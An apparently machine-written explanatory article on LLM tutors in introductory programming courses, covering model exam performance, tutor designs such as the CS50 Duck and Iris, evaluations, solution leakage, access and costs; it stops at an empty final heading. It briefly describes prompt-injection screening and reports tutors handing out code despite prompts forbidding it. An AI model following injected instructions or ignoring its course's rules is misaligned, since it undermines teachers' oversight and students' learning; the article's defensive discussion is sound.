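# Large language models as tutors in introductory programming courses: benefits, risks and institutional policy

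## What does an introductory programming course teach, and what can language models now do in it?

An introductory programming course teaches people who have never programmed to write small programs that work. Computer science departments call this course CS1 and the one after it CS2. Many CS1 students will go on to study other subjects, and classes often have several hundred students. Since about 2021, large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have been able to do a growing share of the work set in CS1. They can also explain that work to a student at any hour. Universities therefore have to decide when and for what students may use LLMs, and teachers have to find out whether students who use them still learn to program.

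### What students learn, and how

A typical beginners' course in Python, a widely taught programming language, starts with variables and simple input and output. It goes on to conditions and loops and ends with functions and ways of storing data, such as lists. Students practise four skills on this material: tracing code, writing it, testing it and debugging it. A small assignment shows all of them. The student has to write a function that returns the average of the positive numbers in a list, or 0 if there are none. One correct answer is:

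```python
def average_positive(numbers):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > 0:
            total = total + n
            count = count + 1
    if count == 0:
        return 0
    return total / count
```

Tracing this code means working through it by hand as the computer would. For the list [4, -2, 8], the total goes to 4, stays at 4 and ends at 12, the count ends at 2, and the function returns 6. Testing means choosing inputs that could expose a mistake. The list [-3] is a good choice because a program without the check for a count of zero would divide by zero and crash.

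Debugging begins when a test fails. Suppose a student indents the last line of the function one step too far. Python treats it as part of the branch for lists without positive numbers, so the function returns None for [4, -2, 8], though it still gives the right answer for [-3]. No error message appears, so the student has to trace the code to find the mistake.

Suppose two students hand in the ten correct lines. One wrote them in an hour, after several failed attempts, and the other copied them from a chatbot. An autograder, which is software that runs each submission on prepared inputs, gives both full marks. If the teacher then asks for the average of the even numbers instead, the first student changes one condition, and the second may not know which line to change. The course exists to teach students to write such programs, since nobody needs the programs themselves. Teachers accepted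 a correct program as evidence that a student could write one because students who couldn't had to find a willing friend or pay someone.

Students learn to program mostly by practice, so introductory courses rely heavily on weekly assignments. *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* (Denny, Prather and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular, evidence-based approach in which students write code for many small exercises, each checked by hand or by an autograder. CS50's *Problem Sets*, from Harvard's introductory course, have students implement each week's concepts in code. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a white paper from workshops held by the National University of Singapore and Google, describes such courses as based on the assumption that the struggle to master programming was the main way students developed computational thinking.

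Frequent assignments worth few marks let students make mistakes early, with little effect on their grade. Kästner (2026) notes in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* that the evidence favours such assignments, with feedback, over a few high-stakes exams.

Feedback takes the most staff time in an introductory programming course. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) summarises an online workshop held in July 2026, where one discussion of what teachers can realistically grade centred on a ratio of more than 400 students to a handful of teaching assistants. If there are five assistants, and each spends eight hours a week answering questions, each student gets about six minutes a week. Many students will want that time on the day before the deadline. An autograder is available all night, but it usually reports only the first or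 most prominent failure, perhaps with a hint, and students cannot ask it questions.

### How a language model writes code

An LLM is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developers train it on huge amounts of text and code, adjusting those values until the model predicts well what comes next. To write a program, the model takes the student's request and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the program is complete. After the line that sets the total to 0 in the example above, a line that sets a count to 0 is likely, because many programs in the training data continue that way. The choice of token usually involves some chance, so the same request can produce different programs. A model on its own can write a program that looks right but fails,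 because this process never runs the code.

### From exam questions to whole projects

The first model to worry CS1 teachers was OpenAI's Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on code from more than 50 million public repositories. In *The Robots Are Coming* (2022), James Finnie-Ansley and colleagues gave Codex, word for word, every question from two Python exams that a CS1 class had already taken. They ran its answers on the same test cases, applied the same penalties for wrong submissions, and corrected only trivial formatting errors. Denny and colleagues, a group that includes Finnie-Ansley, report scores of 78.5% and 78.0%. Among the 71 students who took both exams, Codex would have ranked 17th.

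Codex did badly when a question banned a certain language feature, and when it had to infer the rules for a printed pattern from examples. The same team also tested it on the Rainfall problem, which has long been popular with computing education researchers and closely resembles the averaging exercise above. They wrote seven versions, collected 50 answers to each and ran every answer on ten test cases. The average score was close to 50%. Codex often failed on collections with no valid values, the case that the zero check handles in the example.

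The following scores are now out of date. Early in 2023, *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?* (2023) found that the GPT models then available could not pass three Python courses, though they could earn a learner more than 55% of the marks. After GPT-4 came out that March, Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Thrilled by Your Progress!*, repeated the exercise on the same 599 assessments. GPT-4 answered about 84% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 65% for GPT-3.5 and 37.5% for the original GPT-3.

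Some of GPT-4's errors were in tracing. In one question, the program's final print line was commented out, so the computer would skip it. GPT-4 followed the code's apparent purpose and answered as if the line would run.

On the programming projects, which make up about 80% of the grade in one of the three courses, GPT-4 earned 71.7% of the points with its first submissions. Savelka and colleagues then passed the autograder's messages back to the model and let it try again until it reached full marks or stopped changing its answer, which raised the score to 83.4%. GPT-4 did worst on a project about debugging, testing and packaging, where it earned 42 of 95 points, partly because several tasks required a debugger, a command line or the ability to move files, and it had none of these.

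By 2026, ordinary chatbots were outscoring the average student. *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2026) tested five of them on a first-year course at the University of Tartu in Estonia. The course teaches Java and requires an introductory Python course first, so it is a step beyond CS1. The chatbots were given the original tasks in Estonian, and the course instructor graded only their first responses, using the usual scheme. Four of the chatbots were free versions, and the fifth, Copilot, is free to Tartu's students.

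| | Test 1 (of 16) | Test 2 (of 16) | Exam (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student average | 14.61 | 13.39 | 26.90 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.75 | 15.00 | 31.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.75 | 15.67 | 29.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.00 | 16.00 | 30.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.00 | 10.67 | 30.95 |
| M365 Copilot | 10.67 | 16.00 | 29.49 |

A year earlier, ChatGPT had averaged 23.82 on the same exam questions, which put it in the bottom quarter of the class. In 2026, chatbots were still weak on questions about interfaces and abstract classes (ways of stating what a piece of code must offer without writing all of it) and on questions that involved matching code with a picture. No chatbot scored in the top tenth of students on the exam.

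The two scores of 10.67 have a simpler explanation. Each chatbot took three versions of each test, and in both cases one program got zero under the course's rules because it would not compile, meaning that Java could not translate it into a form that runs. Claude had left out a single import statement, an error that anyone compiling the program would have seen. With that line added, its answer would have earned full marks.

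A coding agent is an LLM inside software that lets it act on a computer. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes tools that plan a task in several steps, run commands, read and write files and revise their own output. These tools have the command line and file access that GPT-4 lacked, and they have a built-in version of the cycle that Savelka's team built by hand, in which error messages go back to the model. According to *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), the user's main role becomes prompting and reviewing while the AI writes most of the code.

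The clearest evidence of what agents can do in coursework comes from courses harder than CS1. Kästner, who teaches an upper-level course at Carnegie Mellon University on software built around machine learning, writes that agents could do all of his assignments. At the workshop that Akbar and colleagues summarise, a teacher of systems programming expected that an agent could now complete her open-ended project. One participant held that AI-resistant programming assignments are no longer possible, and a facilitator replied that they are possible but stay resistant for perhaps a semester. These are teachers' judgements, not scores, and people who sign up for such a workshop are likely to be worried already, but their views agree with the direction of the measurements. Researchers now also use coursework to evaluate agents. *LoopsBench* (2026) includes 112 programming projects from 30 universities,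 with handouts, starter code and the instructors' own tests.

CS1 homework is shorter than any of this and has more exact instructions. It often comes with an autograder whose messages an agent can use. A teacher should assume that a student with an agent can hand in correct solutions to most or all of it.

### Measuring what students learn

A model's exam score shows what a student could hand in by using the model, but it doesn't measure what the student would learn. Researchers studying learning have to separate supported performance, which is how well a student does while AI is available, from performance on an unassisted test, which the student takes without AI. *Agentivism* (2026), which proposes a theory of learning with AI, bases its criterion on the second: learning has occurred when someone can later explain, adapt or apply what they first achieved with AI, with less support or none.

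Students can do better on problems while they have a language model's help, and then do worse without it. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* cites an experiment in school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised students' scores on practice problems by 48%, but on exams taken without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had access.

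That experiment was a randomised controlled trial (RCT), in which researchers assign people to conditions by chance. They do this because students who choose to use an AI tutor differ from those who do not. They may be keener, or further behind, and either difference could change their marks regardless of the tutor. With random assignment and enough students, the groups are alike on average at the start, so a later difference larger than chance would explain is due to the condition.

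Trials use different tests with different maximum scores, so researchers often convert results into an effect size. The commonest is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. The Tartu exam supplies realistic numbers. Students there averaged 26.90 points with a standard deviation of 3.62. Suppose that a course gave a randomly chosen half of its students an AI tutor, that this half averaged 28.71 on the exam and the other half 26.90, and that scores spread equally in both. Then

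d = (28.71 − 26.90) / 3.62 = 0.50

If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect size (d) of 0.50 means that the average student with the tutor would do better than about 69% of the students without it. On an unassisted exam, that is a gain in what students can do themselves, but on homework done with AI at hand, it may come entirely from the AI.

Whether a student gains or loses in this way depends heavily on what they ask for. A student whose averaging function returns nothing for [4, -2, 8] can paste it into a chatbot and ask why. The model can point to the last line, explain how Python groups lines by indentation and suggest a list to trace by hand, which is roughly what a good teaching assistant would do in six minutes. The student can instead paste in the assignment and receive ten correct lines of code. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (Groher and Heissenberger, 2026)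 describes LLMs as offering "immediate explanations and even full solutions". Students can get either from the same chatbot, and the full solution takes less effort to use.

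## How does a language-model tutor for programming work?

A course tutor is an LLM-based assistant that a course sets up to guide students without giving them full solutions. It usually runs on the same kind of model as a general chatbot, a product like ChatGPT that students use without restrictions set by the course. It differs in the software around the model, which adds information and teaching rules to the student's question and may check the reply before the student sees it. A guardrail is a rule or check that limits what the tutor reveals.

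Three universities have described their tutors in detail. Harvard's CS50 has offered the CS50 Duck since 2023. The name comes from rubber-duck debugging, in which programmers explain their code to a toy duck until they notice the mistake. The Technical University of Munich built Iris into Artemis, the platform where its students work on exercises. At Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria, Groher, Heissenberger and a colleague built a Python tutor for business students.

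### One question, step by step

Suppose a beginner has to write a function that adds up a list of prices. She writes:

```python
def total_price(prices):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(prices) + 1):
        total = total + prices[i]
    return total
```

For the list [3, 5, 4], the function should return 12, but it crashes with the message "IndexError: list index out of range". Python numbers the positions in a list from 0, so the three prices are at positions 0, 1 and 2, but this loop visits positions 1, 2 and 3. It skips the first price and then fails because position 3 does not exist. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. The message is little help to a beginner because it points to the line that does the adding, while the mistake is in the line above.

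If the student pastes her code and the message into a general chatbot, it will usually explain that positions start at 0 and then repeat the whole function with `range(len(prices))` in the loop. The reply is correct, but she can copy the code without reading the explanation.

A course tutor's software first collects the material a teaching assistant would want to see. According to *Exercise Chat*, a page of the documentation for the tutor Iris, Iris automatically receives the exercise text, the student's latest code, the compiler's output and the results of the course's tests. The student can then ask why her code crashes without supplying this material herself.

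Some tutors screen each question before answering it. In the first version of Iris, the model rated each question's relevance from 1 to 10, and students whose question scored below 5 received a standard request to rephrase it (Bassner, Frankford and Krusche, *Iris*, 2024). CS50's server removes personal details and looks for unusual patterns of symbols, which can mean that a student is trying to trick the model into ignoring its rules (prompt injection) (Liu, Zenke and colleagues, *Teaching CS50 with AI*, 2024). When the server finds such a pattern, it uses a separate request to have the model classify the message as normal or as an attack, and it ends the session if the message is classified as an attack.

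The software can then look up relevant course material and give it to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This makes invented facts less likely and keeps the reply close to the lecturer's terms and methods. To use RAG, CS50 cut its lecture captions into 30-second segments and converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the server converts it into an embedding too and searches for the segments whose embeddings are nearest.

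To see how the search works, suppose that embeddings had only two numbers. The student's question is at (0.8, 0.3), a lecture segment about list positions is at (0.7, 0.4), and a segment about web servers is at (0.1, 0.9). The distances from the question are

√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14 and √(0.7² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.92

so the software picks the segment about list positions and adds its text to the request. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The slides of a workshop that CS50 (2025) ran for teachers follow the question "What is flask?" to the moment in a lecture that introduces Flask, a library for building web applications. The server pastes that passage below the question as useful information.

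The software places all this below a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the course writes. In the workshop slides, the Duck's prompt opens with "You are a friendly and supportive teaching assistant for CS50," then limits the Duck to computer science and rules out full answers to problem sets. The 2024 prompt for Iris was stricter. It described an excellent tutor who "never under any circumstances responds with code, pseudocode, or implementations of concrete functionalities" and who gives one clue or counter-question instead. It also contained sample questions with suitable answers, including a polite refusal to a student who wants the complete solution.

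The model now generates a draft. For the price function, a good one might read, "Your loop crashes on its last pass. What is the value of i at that point, and which positions does a list of three prices have?"

Some tutors then check the draft before the student sees it. Bassner and colleagues added a check to Iris because GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model they used, tended to give solutions despite its instructions. Iris compared each draft with the rules for an excellent tutor and revised any draft that broke them. In an interview with Larkin (2026), *Taming the Duck, for starters*, CS50's instructor, David Malan, describes a similar step in which the course's own code evaluates a reply and sometimes rejects it or requests another. A draft that contained the corrected `range` line should fail either check.

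The student works out that i is 3 and that there is no position 3. She changes the loop to `range(1, len(prices))`. The crash disappears, and the function returns 9.

Her change stops the crash but fixes only half of the mistake, which often happens after a hint. When she writes back that the total is wrong, the software sends the model her new code along with the entire conversation, since the model keeps no memory between requests. The next reply can therefore build on her last step: "The crash is gone. Write down each value of i and the price at that position. Which price never appears?" She finds that the first price is missing and starts the loop at 0. This took two exchanges and several minutes, whereas a general chatbot would have fixed the function at once. The design rests on the assumption that she will remember the rule better for having found it herself.

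Finally, the software records the exchange. The Linz tutor logs each prompt with the time, the cost and an identifier for the conversation, and developers can use such logs to see what students ask and where replies go wrong. The logs also contain students' code and show what confuses them. Students on Artemis choose whether to use AI, and according to its student guide, *Iris, the AI Tutor*, the platform never sends their email address or registration number to a model. Some universities also offer a version that runs on their own computers, but its replies are slower and weaker.

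### The Duck, Iris and the Linz tutor compared

| | CS50 Duck | Iris | Linz tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where students find it | Website, code editor, discussion forum | Exercise, lecture and course pages; code editor | One web page with task, editor and chat |
| How it gets the student's code | The student pastes or highlights it | Automatically, with test results | Automatically, if the student switches this on |
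| Material for RAG | Lecture captions | Slides, lecture transcripts, answers to common questions | Slides, code examples, assignments, explanatory texts |
| What holds back solutions | System prompt and a check on replies | System prompt and a check on replies | System prompt |

The Duck began as one of a set of tools. Students can highlight lines in the code editor to get an explanation in plain English, or compare their code with a better-formatted version. Staff can endorse, correct or delete the Duck's answers on the course's discussion forum. For the 2025–26 edition of its school course, CS50 added a button for help with failed commands and another for comments on the code's design.

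The Duck also limits how many messages students can send. In the 2023 version, each student started with ten hearts, each message used one, and one heart came back every three minutes. That allowed about 30 messages in the first hour and 20 in every hour after it. Liu and colleagues wanted to limit costs and make students think before asking. Some students asked to remove the limit because they preferred to chat freely. Malan told Larkin that a few students had asked around 200 questions, far more than a human teacher would answer before sending someone back to their desk. He said the course is still adjusting the limit.

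Iris has changed more than the Duck since its first version. In 2024, it followed a fixed sequence in which the model was given a list of the student's file names and chose which files to read. Iris' *Architecture* describes the current version as an agent. The model can request the student's code, the test results or a search of the lectures, and repeat such requests until it has enough information to answer. It may need no requests for a greeting and several for a hard bug. When a reply draws on a lecture, it links to the slide or the moment in the video.

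Its developers have also divided help into four levels, which Iris' *Pedagogical Design* presents as scaffolding, meaning temporary support that lets a learner do a task just beyond their current ability. Applied to the price function, they might look like this:

1. A subtle hint: "Look again at the numbers inside `range`."
2. A guiding question: "What is i on the pass that crashes?"
3. Feedback on the approach: "Your loop should visit every position once. Compare where it starts and ends with how Python numbers a list."
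4. A parallel example: "A building has three floors, and the ground floor is number 0. What number is the top floor?"

Iris starts with the least help and gives more only if the student is still stuck. If a draft reply reveals too much, the software generates a less specific one. After repeated failed builds, Iris may offer a hint before the student asks. Instructors can add instructions and choose how much support students get, but Artemis does not allow complete solutions under any setting.

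The Linz tutor is the simplest of the three. Its team uploaded the course materials to OpenAI's service, which searches them and generates the replies, and built a web page that shows the task, the student's code and the chat side by side. The requirements limit answers to concepts the course covers. The tutor should refuse other questions, so a student who has read ahead may find it less useful than a textbook.

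Groher and Heissenberger gave students the tutor for four weeks and sorted 304 of their questions into categories. Students most often asked for explanations of concepts (61 questions), followed by requests to write the code (47, about 15% of the total), questions about how to do something (38) and questions about errors in code (34). The researchers conclude that students used the tutor mainly to learn. However, they counted only questions that students sent without attaching the task or their code, which excludes the situation they built the tutor for and probably understates how much debugging went on. The requests for code also show that many students still tried to get the solution.

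CodeHelp and CodeAid are earlier designs. In CodeHelp, students entered their code and question in a web form and received hints, and a filter removed solution code from the reply. CodeAid, at the University of Toronto, explained single lines, pointed out the student's errors and provided pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-ordinary language. Developers disagree about whether to allow pseudocode, and the 2024 prompt for Iris banned it. In a short exercise, pseudocode can reveal the whole solution. For example, "Start at position 0, stop after the last position and add each price" contains no Python, but it leaves the student working on the price function with nothing to figure out.

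### How developers test and improve a tutor

An autograder can check whether a program works, but no similar test exists for whether a hint is good. Two experienced teachers may disagree about how much to tell the student with the price function. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Improving AI in CS50* by having people who teach the course compare pairs of replies.

A study in summer 2024 compared two replies to each of 50 questions that students had sent to the Duck, CS50's language-model tutor. One reply came from the system prompt then in use, and the other from a new prompt that told the model to ask leading questions instead of diagnosing errors. Twenty-nine current or former CS50 teaching assistants chose the better reply or marked the two as equal.

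| Type of question | Preferred old prompt | Preferred new prompt | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (15 questions) | 41% | 54% | 5% |
| Debugging (15) | 53% | 46% | 2% |
| Error messages (10) | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| Introductory coding (5) | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| Computer science concepts (5) | 26% | 27% | 46% |

The fellows did not clearly prefer either prompt. Those with at least two semesters of experience preferred the questioning style, even for debugging (52% to 46%). In their comments, some fellows complained that the old prompt made the tutor do the student's thinking, and others that the new one made it offer too little to a student under stress. One fellow noted a flaw in the test, which was that a first reply that only asks a question is hard to judge without seeing what comes next. The same is true of the price function, where half of the tutor's help came in its second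 reply.

Human grading is slow, so the team also had GPT-4 compare the replies. Its instructions began with the question "Which response is from the better tutor?" The team ran the comparison ten times on each pair and took the most frequent choice. GPT-4 favoured the new prompt in 25.5 cases and the old one in 15, with 9.5 ties (the halves come from splitting tied votes). It made the same choice in at least eight of the ten runs for 44 of the 50 questions.

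The team reports that GPT-4 agreed with human judgement 82% of the time. This measure is lenient, because GPT-4 only had to match any one of the developers' choice, the fellows' most common choice or the experienced fellows' most common choice. Model grading is still useful for screening thousands of replies after a change, if staff check a sample.

The team then tried two methods that go beyond rewording the instructions. In few-shot prompting, developers put sample exchanges into the system prompt for the model to imitate, as in the 2024 version of Iris. The new Duck prompt contained four examples. This method is quick to set up, but the software has to send the examples with every request, which makes the prompt longer and costs money. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples, so the prompt doesn't have to include them. CS50 wrote 50 conversations for fine-tuning.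 In some, the tutor declines to write code, and in others it helps a student find a bug.

In the second test, 72 teaching fellows from Harvard and Yale played the student in full conversations with two versions at a time, then picked the better one. Across 480 comparisons, they preferred the few-shot and fine-tuned versions to the original about 60% of the time, a real but modest improvement. The comparisons did not show which of the two new versions was better. All versions in this test ran on GPT-4o-mini, the only model the team could fine-tune at the time.

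These methods measure whether a reply looks like good teaching to people who teach, so a tutor that hands out solutions will fail. However, a fellow who plays a confused beginner already knows where the bug is, and so may find a hint clear when a real beginner would not.

### Where tutors fail

In the largest published count of what a tutor reveals, Liu and colleagues searched 10 million messages from conversations with the Duck for blocks of code. They found them in 22% of replies and 48% of conversations, even though the prompt forbade direct code solutions. Not every block was a leaked solution, since the search counted two-line illustrations as well as finished assignments. But the team found that replies offering "a basic example" often contained the full answer, and that some examples needed only small changes to become one.

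They attribute this to what they call instruction dilution, in which a model stops following some of its rules when the prompt is long and detailed. Their prompt was close to 1,000 tokens. None of their comparisons isolates prompt length, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. The advice in Iris' *Custom Instructions* is similar: a few well-chosen sentences work better than a long list.

A tutor can also get worse even if nobody at the university has changed it. After CS50 moved from GPT-4 to the newer GPT-4o, the share of conversations with code blocks rose from 44% to 56%. A course that depends on a company's model therefore needs to repeat its tests whenever the model changes. Both models are now old, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often today's tutors leak solutions. But in September 2026 Malan still said that instructions alone tend not to be enough. Checking each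 reply separately may also miss a student who collects a solution one line at a time.

Wrong hints are harder to catch than leaked code. In summer 2023, a senior member of CS50's staff reviewed 64 of the Duck's forum answers and judged 22 of the 25 about course content and 30 of the 39 about administration to be correct. The sample was small and came from an early model, and only one person graded it. Liu and colleagues were more worried about tone, because the Duck sounded equally confident when it was wrong. A student can discover that a program is wrong by running it, but she cannot test a hint this way. If a tutor had told the student with the price function to check whether her list was empty, she might have spent an hour on it. Links to lecture slides help only in part. They show where Iris found support for a claim, but Artemis displays a warning that this does not make the answer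 right.

Even a correct hint can be too vague to use. Linz students agreed that the tutor avoided complete solutions (an average rating of 4.18), but were less sure that they could develop new solutions from its hints (3.36, below the survey's overall average of 3.84). Iris' *Study Results* summarises a laboratory study with 33 students, in which some of those who used Iris wanted more explicit hints and others valued its restraint. A single level of help will therefore disappoint some students. Moving up through levels of help, as Iris does, is a sensible answer, but the software has to distinguish students who are stuck from those who are impatient, and their messages may look the same.

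Impatient students can also turn to outside chatbots, where a course tutor's guardrails don't apply. CS50 forbids these chatbots, but students can easily open one in another browser tab. Students in the laboratory study put speed before learning when they were short of time, and deadlines create the same pressure every week. In a later and larger trial of Iris, students rated ChatGPT as easier to use and better at resolving problems with the exercise. A course tutor's most promising advantage is that it already has the exercise, the code and the test results, so the student does not have to copy or explain anything. Linz students valued this highly, though several complained that slow replies interrupted their work.

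Chatbot companies now offer tutoring through study modes, settings that make a general chatbot ask questions and explain in steps. In 2025, Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude, OpenAI a study mode for ChatGPT and Google a mode called Guided Learning for Gemini. OpenAI's version launched as a set of system instructions, the same technique that the Duck started with. Study modes offer guided help in any subject to students whose course has no tutor. At launch, though, ChatGPT's study mode had no connection to a course's autograder or to the exercise on the student's screen, and students could switch it off mid-conversation to get the full solution.

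## Does AI tutoring widen access to help, and for whom?

An AI tutor can answer hundreds of students at once, at any hour, often for a few dollars per student each semester, so it brings help to people who had nobody to ask. But many students ignore the tutor their course offers, and those who start with more knowledge tend to benefit more from AI. Students also go to staff less often where AI help is common.

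### Help without a queue

The need for help is greatest in online courses. More than 5 million people had registered for CS50's free online version by the end of 2023, and Liu and colleagues note that these students could often ask only other students for help. In Axios' *AI tutors are already changing higher ed*, CS50's David Malan calls AI help "wonderfully empowering" for people who never had the support that students at elite private colleges get.

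Students on campus can ask staff for help, but they have to wait. *A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (2024) reports that one teacher's students, by asking ChatGPT, no longer had to wait for the appointed time, wait again for their turn on a video call, or share their screen and show everyone their messy code.

By July 2025, the CS50 Duck had 317,000 users and had received 15 million messages, about 21,000 a day, according to workshop slides by Liu and colleagues. In a survey of on-campus students at the end of the autumn 2023 semester, 78% of respondents said they used CS50's AI tools frequently or constantly, and 3% said they never used them.

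At the Technical University of Munich, far fewer students took up the first version of Iris. Bassner and colleagues offered it in three introductory courses with 1,655 students, and 221 of them (13%) sent it ten or more messages. The researchers surveyed these heavier users, and of the 121 who replied, 92% felt comfortable asking Iris questions without worrying about being judged, and 62% felt safe asking it things they would not have the confidence to ask a tutor or professor. This is good evidence that a machine removes some embarrassment for students who use it. The survey left out the other 87% of students, some of whom may have been too unsure of themselves to ask anyone or may have had no need to.

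Even among the heavier users, only 35% preferred Iris to a human tutor, while 48% did not. All three courses had human tutors, which may explain some of the low use. Among management students, 34% sent ten or more messages, compared with only 6% of informatics students. The management students may have needed more help, or the informatics students may have preferred ChatGPT.

### Code in Place

Code in Place is a free online programming course from Stanford in which volunteers teach small groups by video every week. *The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial that the course's staff ran in spring 2023 with 5,831 students from 146 countries. The staff gave 3,581 of the students access to GPT-4 through a chat page inside the course and told them about it by email. The page had instructions that made it harder to get homework answers. Nine days later,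 everyone could take an optional exam.

Only 14.2% of the students with access had used the chat by then. Of all students with access, 44.1% took the exam, compared with 48.4% of those without it, and homework completion fell by a similar amount. The result surprised the researchers because other new features in the same course had raised participation.

The 4.3-percentage-point drop in exam participation amounts to about 154 students. Most of them had probably read the email but never opened the chat, since students who used the chat had the highest exam participation (62.4%). Nie and colleagues suggest that news of GPT-4 made some students doubt that learning to program would lead to a job. The drop was largest among people aged 23 to 40 and those with a little coding experience, which is consistent with this explanation, but the trial did not test it.

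The researchers estimate that students who used the chat gained 6.9 points on the exam (90% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.1), but the gain is not statistically significant after they correct for multiple comparisons.

The trial's most hopeful but weakest result on widening access concerns students from the least developed countries. Among these 180 students, 42.3% of those with access to the chat took the exam, compared with 27.5% of those without. The group is small, and the difference is not significant after the same correction. It amounts to about 16 extra students taking the exam, and only 16 of the 111 with access had used the chat. Chat use could explain the whole difference only if all 16 took the exam and none would have done so otherwise, so chance is the more likely explanation.

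The trial took place when chatbots were new. In a survey after the course, about 2% of students said they had used ChatGPT outside the course. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 2024, 88% of full-time undergraduates in a UK survey were using generative AI for their studies. Such students would already know about chatbots, so participation might not fall again after an email announcing one.

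The course's creators have since put more weight on human contact. In *Creators of Code in Place champion human connection in two new courses* (Burks, 2026), Chris Piech, one of the two creators, said that AI may add to teaching but will not replace teachers. He compared a trial in which ten minutes with a human raised the course completion rate by 10 percentage points with one in which access to a chatbot lowered it by 3 points. In the new course, Code in Place X, students may use AI freely on assignments but must answer a volunteer's questions live every week.

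Piech's comparison probably overstates the benefit of human help. The published trial closest to his description is reported in *TeachNow* (Malik, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Their system let volunteers offer immediate one-to-one help to students working on an assignment. Retention was almost 15% higher among students who had a session than among similar students who could not be offered one. However, only 375 of the 1,056 students who received an offer had a session, and Malik and colleagues acknowledge that those who accept may be keener on the course to begin with. The chatbot trial counted everyone who had access, including the 86% who never used the chatbot. A fair comparison would count everyone who was offered help in both trials.

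Human help did at least reach students who might never have asked for it. Code in Place shows that volunteers can supply a lot of this help. Stanford Digital Education reports about one volunteer for every ten learners and a completion rate of 65%, compared with typically less than 10% for large online courses. The volunteers are probably a large part of the reason, though students also have to apply for a place, which deters people who are only browsing.

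### What it costs to serve 600 students

The price of an AI tutor depends mainly on how many messages students send and how much text the model reads and writes for each one. The following estimate is for a 15-week course with 600 students.

*Explain Your Code* (2026), a report on AI-run oral examinations, gives the listed price of Claude Opus 4.6 as $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output. Suppose that each request contains 4,000 tokens, enough for the tutor's instructions, the exercise, the student's code and the conversation so far, and that each reply has 500. One reply then costs

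(4,000 × $5 + 500 × $25) / 1,000,000 = $0.0325

In late 2023, CS50 paid about $1.90 per student per month and $0.05 per message, which implies 38 messages per student a month, or about 150 a semester. At $0.0325 per message, that usage would cost $2,925 for a course of 600 students, or just under $5 per student.

The bill could be higher because some students might write far more often. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) describes 15 questions on each of 45 class days, or 675 in total, as plausible. Many models also generate reasoning that the student never sees, and companies charge for it as output. In a workshop described in *Educating future engineers about LLMs* (2026), this hidden reasoning accounted for $22.21 of the $23.19 spent on 494 prompts, with an average of about 4,500 reasoning tokens per prompt. Those prompts were for planning tasks, and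 a hint about a loop should need less reasoning.

| Cost for 600 students | 150 messages each | 675 messages each |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden reasoning | $2,925 | $13,163 |
| 4,500 tokens of hidden reasoning per reply | $13,050 | $58,725 |

A course with the largest of these bills could limit messages, as CS50 does, or choose a cheaper model. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* uses a price of $0.0071 per question. At that price, even 675 questions from each of 600 students would cost less than $3,000.

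The software also needs staff to run it. In *Explain Your Code*, a teaching assistant spent about 40 hours running the examination system, and cloud computing cost $198. An AI tutor might need a similar amount of work once built. Assuming an assistant costs $30 an hour, the lowest estimate in the table rises to about $4,300. The same money would pay for 144 hours of an assistant's time, or just under one minute per student per week, while the AI tutor would answer ten messages from each student per week.

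### What small groups achieve, and what they need

No one can teach much in a minute a week. In *What's Old Is New*, Duchi, Hartog and Sun (2026) tested what a course can achieve with far more staff time. They adapted the tutorials of Oxford and Cambridge to an introductory probability course at Stanford in spring 2026 and randomly assigned students to tutorials or to the usual arrangement of staff-graded weekly homework and optional problem-solving classes.

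Students in the tutorials did the same homework, but it no longer counted towards their grade. Instead, they met an instructor or teaching assistant for 50 minutes a week in groups of four, and each student solved one problem at the board without notes. The problems were new variants of the homework, and students didn't know in advance which one they would get. Tutors gave 0, 1 or 2 points for preparation and effort, so a well-prepared student who got stuck could still earn full marks.

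Duchi and colleagues found that tutorials raised scores by 14.9 percentage points on the in-class midterm and 11.4 on the in-class final, after adjusting for a test taken on the first day. On the final, students in the tutorials averaged 59.5% and the others 50.0%.

These gains are large, but they come from 66 students in one probability course. Students in the usual arrangement could skip their weekly class, so some of the difference may come from extra time with staff. The trial also had no group with an AI tutor.

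Duchi and colleagues estimate that, to run the tutorials, a university must have fewer than four students for each weekly hour of assistant time. For 600 students, that means more than 150 hours a week, or more than 2,250 over a 15-week semester. At $30 an hour, this would cost more than $67,500, at least about 16 times the lower estimate for the AI tutor. The added cost would be smaller, since tutorials replace grading and reduce the need for office hours. The researchers' brief survey found that large public universities have roughly three to four students per weekly assistant-hour, so some could just manage the tutorials and others could not. The researchers have also hired senior undergraduates who did well in the tutorials.

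### Who gains less

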